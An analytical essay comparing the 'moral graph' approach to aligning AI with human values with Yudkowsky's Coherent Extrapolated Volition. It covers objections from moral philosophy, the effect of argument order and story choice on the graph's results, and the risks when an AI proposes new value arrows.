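| Had grown up farther together | The calculation includes people's influence on one another | Participants judge values that other people wrote |
| Where the extrapolation converges | The AI leaves options open where humanity's future choices are unpredictable | Some pairs of values stay unranked |
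| Where our wishes cohere | Strong, clear wishes count for more than weak, confused ones | An arrow needs broad agreement |
| Extrapolated as we wish | People's own wishes determine which of their desires count | None |
| Interpreted as we wish | The process can rewrite or replace itself | None |

Participants in the moral graph trial could not change the process. A group who thought that wisdom meant obedience to scripture could reject every story, but could not replace the researchers' definition of "wiser". Yudkowsky wanted CEV to be only a starting point, which would determine what kind of process people would prefer and then be replaced by it. If people's extrapolated wishes were against having such a system at all, it would shut down.

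CEV weighs how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. It also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would greatly value cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand, the AI should stop people from destroying all the cheesecake but not encourage them to fill their lives with it. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should not guess. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might turn out not to want anything in this sense.

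The essay leaves most of the method open. It describes the central calculation as "something complicated" and does not explain how to compare the strength of different people's wishes. Yudkowsky also revised the rules about agreement within days of writing them. He worried they would make a poor starting process hard to replace, and decided they might belong instead in the society CEV creates.

The essay also does not guarantee a good result. If 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. Yudkowsky thought that preventing this by writing a list of rights into the process would amount to taking over the world. As a safeguard, he considered a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI.

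### Small steps and long chains

Real people endorse each step in a moral graph, whereas CEV calculates where people would end up and may act on wishes that nobody has yet had. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for the gap between a person's present views and an extrapolated wish. A person would readily agree with a short-distance wish once someone explained it, would need a long education before agreeing with a medium-distance wish, and would find a long-distance wish incomprehensible. Wisdom judgments cover short distances, because participants read an explanation and agree or disagree on the spot.

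However, short steps can add up to a long distance. Imagine five cards in a chain, with an arrow from each to the next. PageRank, with the usual damping factor of 0.85, gives the last card 3.7 times the score of the first. If 80% of people accept each of the four steps, and their answers to different steps are unrelated, only 41% would accept all four. Some of the others might still prefer the last value to the first, but the procedure does not include that question.

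In Yudkowsky's proposal, an instruction to do something should quickly lose force as distance grows. PageRank tends to do the opposite, because a card gains from every arrow in the chain leading to it. Developers could correct for this by asking some participants to compare the first and last cards directly.

Both proposals also rely on people's own judgments of what is wiser. When a correspondent suggested that a few unusually wise people might have a better vision than everyone else, Yudkowsky asked how an AI could know what was wiser except by looking at those judgments. The AI could find out how people would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, then ask those wiser selves for their definition, and so on. This resembles a chain of arrows in a moral graph, except that the AI imagines the people who judge the later steps. Yudkowsky disliked the idea of giving wiser people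 more votes, which he thought close to disenfranchising the rest. PageRank avoids this by giving extra weight to values rather than people.

### Whether CEV treats people as black boxes

Klingefjord and colleagues object that CEV treats people as black boxes, because the AI observes their behaviour and simulates what they might want. This does not match the 2004 essay, which suggests that the AI might have a complete readout of a person's brain state, or at least an approximate model of their mind. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he wants to protect other people, but a look inside Fred's mind shows that the real cause is hatred, and that Fred hopes to become someone who does not hate.

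The objection fits a later description of CEV better. That description is in the first comment under a post on the forum LessWrong, where crazy88 and a co-author compared CEV with theories in moral philosophy. In it, the AI observes a person and builds a model that predicts their decisions. If the AI can separate the person's values from their factual beliefs, it replaces those beliefs with its own knowledge and runs the model again.

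Klingefjord and colleagues are also right that people could not inspect CEV's process. Yudkowsky guessed that even displaying its reasoning would harm humanity, because people should develop their own philosophy. The AI might therefore examine people's minds without letting them see its reasoning. With a moral graph, people can read the values and arrows, but developers know only what participants chose to tell them.

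Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is a problem for CEV whether the AI works from behaviour or from brain data. In the comment's example, someone is about to drink a glass of bleach. If the AI concludes that the person wants water and has mistaken the bleach for water, it will fetch them water. But the same action also fits a person who wants bleach and knows what is in the glass. The AI could warn them and see whether they put the glass down, but to learn their wants from that, it would have to assume that people who know the facts act on what they want.

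As in Alice's poker game, someone would still have to interpret the brain data. To dismiss Fred's stated reason as a rationalisation, the AI needs an account of which mental states count as motives and which as excuses.

An AI might avoid having to separate a person's values from their beliefs by predicting what the person would say after learning more. In Yudkowsky's ideal version, the AI would predict someone's opinions after they had gained new knowledge, thought for a year, and grown up for fifty more. The 2018 proof does not rule out such predictions, since its imaginary observer already knows what a person would do after any history. But the AI would still have to decide which histories count as growing up and which as corruption.

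Arbital's article *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* recognises this difficulty. It distinguishes valid arguments from those that merely change people's minds, and warns that even a pattern of rotating spirals might change someone's mind by in effect hacking their brain. It would draw the line where people themselves would endorse drawing it. This is a normative assumption about which of their judgments to trust, and moral graphs rely on a similar one about wisdom judgments.

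### Advisers who know too much

CEV resembles ideal advisor theories in moral philosophy, which hold that something is good for a person if a fully informed, rational version of them would advise them to pursue it. The theories refer to advice because the person and this idealized version have different needs. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but their fully informed self would already know.

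crazy88 and the co-author apply four objections by the philosopher David Sobel to CEV. The first is that a person's ideal self would change over time, so its earlier and later versions might give conflicting advice. The next two assume that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can prevent a person from judging another fairly. An adviser would then have to live each life, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Those memories might not convey what each life was like from the inside, and the experience might drive the adviser mad. Finally, an adviser who had known such perfection might decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

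Connie Rosati made two further objections in a 1995 article, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. First, people may not care what their adviser wants for them. Suppose someone freely points out their friends' faults. The adviser needs empathy to understand how this hurts, but a person without empathy may be unmoved by an empathetic adviser's wishes. Second, an adviser who could fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and an insensitive one might need a personality so changeable that it gave them no basis for preferring either.

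Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require full information. They might not apply to a theory based on what people would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing. gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's argument, quotes the philosopher Mark Murphy making a similar point about Sobel and Rosati.

crazy88 and the co-author suggest that CEV could simulate several versions of a person who have developed along different paths, and have them vote and trade like a parliament. No version would need to forget anything, and the votes would combine their conflicting advice. But no member would have experienced every life, and if most possible lives drove the person mad, a randomly chosen parliament might have a mad majority. They also note that CEV has an easier task than the philosophers' theories, because it only has to estimate what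 is good for people, not define it.

Judging single steps avoids most of these problems. A participant compares two values and doesn't have to survey every possible life, so amnesia does not arise and there is little risk of madness or contempt for ordinary people. But conflicting voices remain, because people who have changed their values in opposite directions may each consider their own change an improvement. Participants also judge changes they have not lived through, which is a weakness if Sobel is right that some lives can be judged only by living them. And a parent who values obedience may see the point of the next card in a chain but not of one four steps further on, so Rosati's first objection applies again.

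Another puzzle is why people's improved judgments should count for more than their present ones. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* quotes the philosopher David Enoch's comparison with a watch. We keep a watch's battery charged because the watch is supposed to track the time, and the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and the battery would not matter.

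Similarly, if people's judgments are what make one value wiser than another, it is unclear why people should reflect before they judge. If wisdom is instead independent of their judgments, reflection makes sense, but the majority can be wrong. Klingefjord and colleagues expect values to become wiser as more people take part, which fits better with the view that wisdom is independent. Someone who thinks judgments determine wisdom could reply that reflection matters because people want their considered judgments to count for more than their hasty ones. Yudkowsky relies on a similar idea when he says that people's own wishes should govern the extrapolation.

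### The order of arguments and the choice of stories

Even careful reflection may lead to different values depending on what people hear first. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one reader considered whether they would have different values if they had read Yudkowsky before the philosopher Peter Singer. Another participant thought it broadly correct that someone who hears a convincing argument A but not B will form different life goals from someone who hears only B. The first reader agreed, but hoped that the order of arguments would rarely make something very important to them unimportant, provided nobody was trying to steer them.

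Yudkowsky thought that different possible futures of Fred would probably design different AIs, and he wanted CEV to survey the range of outcomes and keep options open where those futures diverged. He also accepted that different starting processes might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. He did not mind which one humanity got, as long as the result was a good place to live.

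In a moral graph, the choice of stories can have the same effect as the order of arguments. Suppose participants would accept three well-told stories: one from discipline to curiosity, one from curiosity to closeness, and one from closeness back to discipline. If GPT-4 writes only two of them, the winner depends on which one is missing:

| Stories that GPT-4 writes | Value that PageRank puts first |
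|---|---|
| Discipline to curiosity, curiosity to closeness | Closeness |
| Curiosity to closeness, closeness to discipline | Discipline |
| Closeness to discipline, discipline to curiosity | Curiosity |

The participants' views are the same in every row, and none of the graphs contains a cycle that would alert the researchers. They would discover the inconsistency only by testing the missing story. Testing every pair of the trial's 85 values in both directions would take 7,140 stories. At 15 judgments per story and three per participant, that would require 35,700 people. But ten values that compete in one context would need only 90 stories and 450 people, so researchers could feasibly check the most important contexts.

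In a comment on *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Wei Dai asked whether an AI could treat the values it learns as "interim", meaning what people want while they are still working out their real values, so that it would not become too attached to them. One commenter replied that uncertainty about the utility function might be enough if the AI also expected people to make systematic mistakes, but that the problem seemed hard and no one had yet tackled it in the literature.

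A moral graph fits this idea because a winning card is only the wisest so far, and new arrows can displace it. But a model trained to follow the card would not necessarily treat it as temporary. Treating it as temporary would mean not closing off changes that people might later want. For instance, a homework tutor that follows a curiosity card might keep some regular practice in a child's week in case the parents come to value discipline again. The training methods that Klingefjord and colleagues suggest reward a model for following the winning card, not for keeping such options open.

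### How coherent the trial's graph was

Both proposals assume that people disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky thought many disagreements would disappear if people knew more facts and found better solutions to their problems. He also thought hatreds tend to cancel out because hostile groups want opposite things, while the wishes of people who love everyone, like Gandhi, add up.

The moral graph trial seems to offer some support for the assumption, though its single cycle could be due to chance. Klingefjord and colleagues omitted only about 4% of conflicts, leaving those to the model's discretion, and found just one small cycle. At most 84 arrows can connect 85 cards without forming a loop, so a graph with 100 arrows must have at least 16 loops, ignoring the arrows' directions and contexts. If the arrows pointed in random directions, a loop of three cards would be a cycle a quarter of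 the time, and a loop of five one time in sixteen. Sixteen loops of three would therefore produce about four cycles by chance, but sixteen loops of five only about one. We don't know how long the loops were, so we cannot tell whether the trial produced fewer cycles than chance would.

GPT-4 may also have contributed to the coherence, since it wrote the stories. If those stories ranked the values consistently by wisdom, readers who accepted them would produce few cycles even if their own views were inconsistent. Researchers could test this by checking for cycles in a graph built from stories that ran in both directions between values.

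The procedure cannot resolve conflicts over what Klingefjord and colleagues call hard power, where one side can win only if the other loses. They expect such conflicts to appear as cycles in the graph, and suggest either training separate, personalised models or settling them another way, such as by voting. Suppose farmers upstream and downstream need the same water during a drought. Personalised models could give each farmer advice that suits their values, but this would not decide who gets the water. If the farmers' extrapolated wishes still conflicted, CEV might not intervene, which would leave the water with the upstream farmers.

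Edelman's later work puts more emphasis on lasting differences between people. In the Jim Rutt Show episode *Joe Edelman on Full-Stack AI Alignment*, the host welcomes the aim of respecting the diverse ways people pursue flourishing. Doing so is easiest when people can live by their own values without getting in one another's way, which the farmers cannot do.

### When an AI adds the arrows

Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent AI could extend the moral graph. People would check each new arrow themselves, or check weaker AI systems that did so. This would bring the method close to CEV, because an AI would work out where moral learning leads. The main difference is that people could inspect and reject the steps.

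Checking steps has an advantage over checking outcomes. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might have questioned abolition if this was where it led. A Last Judge could reject a good future for similar reasons. Someone who considered the changes one at a time, with an argument for each, might come to accept them. But an AI could also lead people to a bad future gradually, without their ever seeing how far they had come.

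Small errors also accumulate. If 98% of the steps that people accept are real improvements, and the errors are independent, a chain of 50 steps has only a 36% chance of containing no mistakes. An early mistake could affect every step after it.

A superintelligent AI could also propose far more arrows than people could check. If it added a million and each needed 15 judgments, five million people would have to make three judgments each. Other AI systems would have to do most of the checking, and people would have to trust those systems' judgments of wisdom.

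A reader of *New paper on aligning AI with human values* warned against letting the AI's proposals form an optimisation feedback loop unless researchers were really sure about it. Such a loop would form if developers rewarded an AI whenever people accepted its arrows, added those arrows to the graph, and trained the next AI on the result. Each round would favour the kinds of story people accepted, and the next AI would start from the values those stories had spread.

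Arbital's version of extrapolated volition has some protection against this, because it ties what is right to the mind a person has now. If a pill made someone approve of murder, murder would still be wrong. A moral graph lacks this protection, since it counts whatever people say after reading the stories. Developers could add some protection by asking people who had read none of the AI's earlier stories to compare the original values with the new ones.

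The AI might also have to recognise when it or another system was manipulating people. In the comment about interim values, Dai argued that an AI able to distinguish manipulation from good-faith discussion would be only a small step from helping with moral reasoning. Protecting people's reflection may therefore not be much easier than helping them reason about morality. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discusses whether people need to solve metaphilosophy, the question of how philosophical reasoning works, before they can trust AI systems to answer crucial questions about the long-run future.

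Others are more hopeful. According to *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, the researcher davidad, who directs a safeguarded AI programme at the research agency ARIA, thinks some AI systems are already aligned enough that further reflection will probably keep them aligned. If so, an AI that extends a moral graph may need only light supervision. But the process would then depend on the AI's existing values, so developers would need good evidence that those values were sound before relaxing supervision.

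Developers could reduce the risk by borrowing Yudkowsky's distinction between warnings and instructions. At first, they could let the AI use an arrow to question an existing value but not to replace it. For instance, if the AI concluded that daily homework was damaging something parents had overlooked, a tutoring model would raise the concern with them and keep the routine until they decided.
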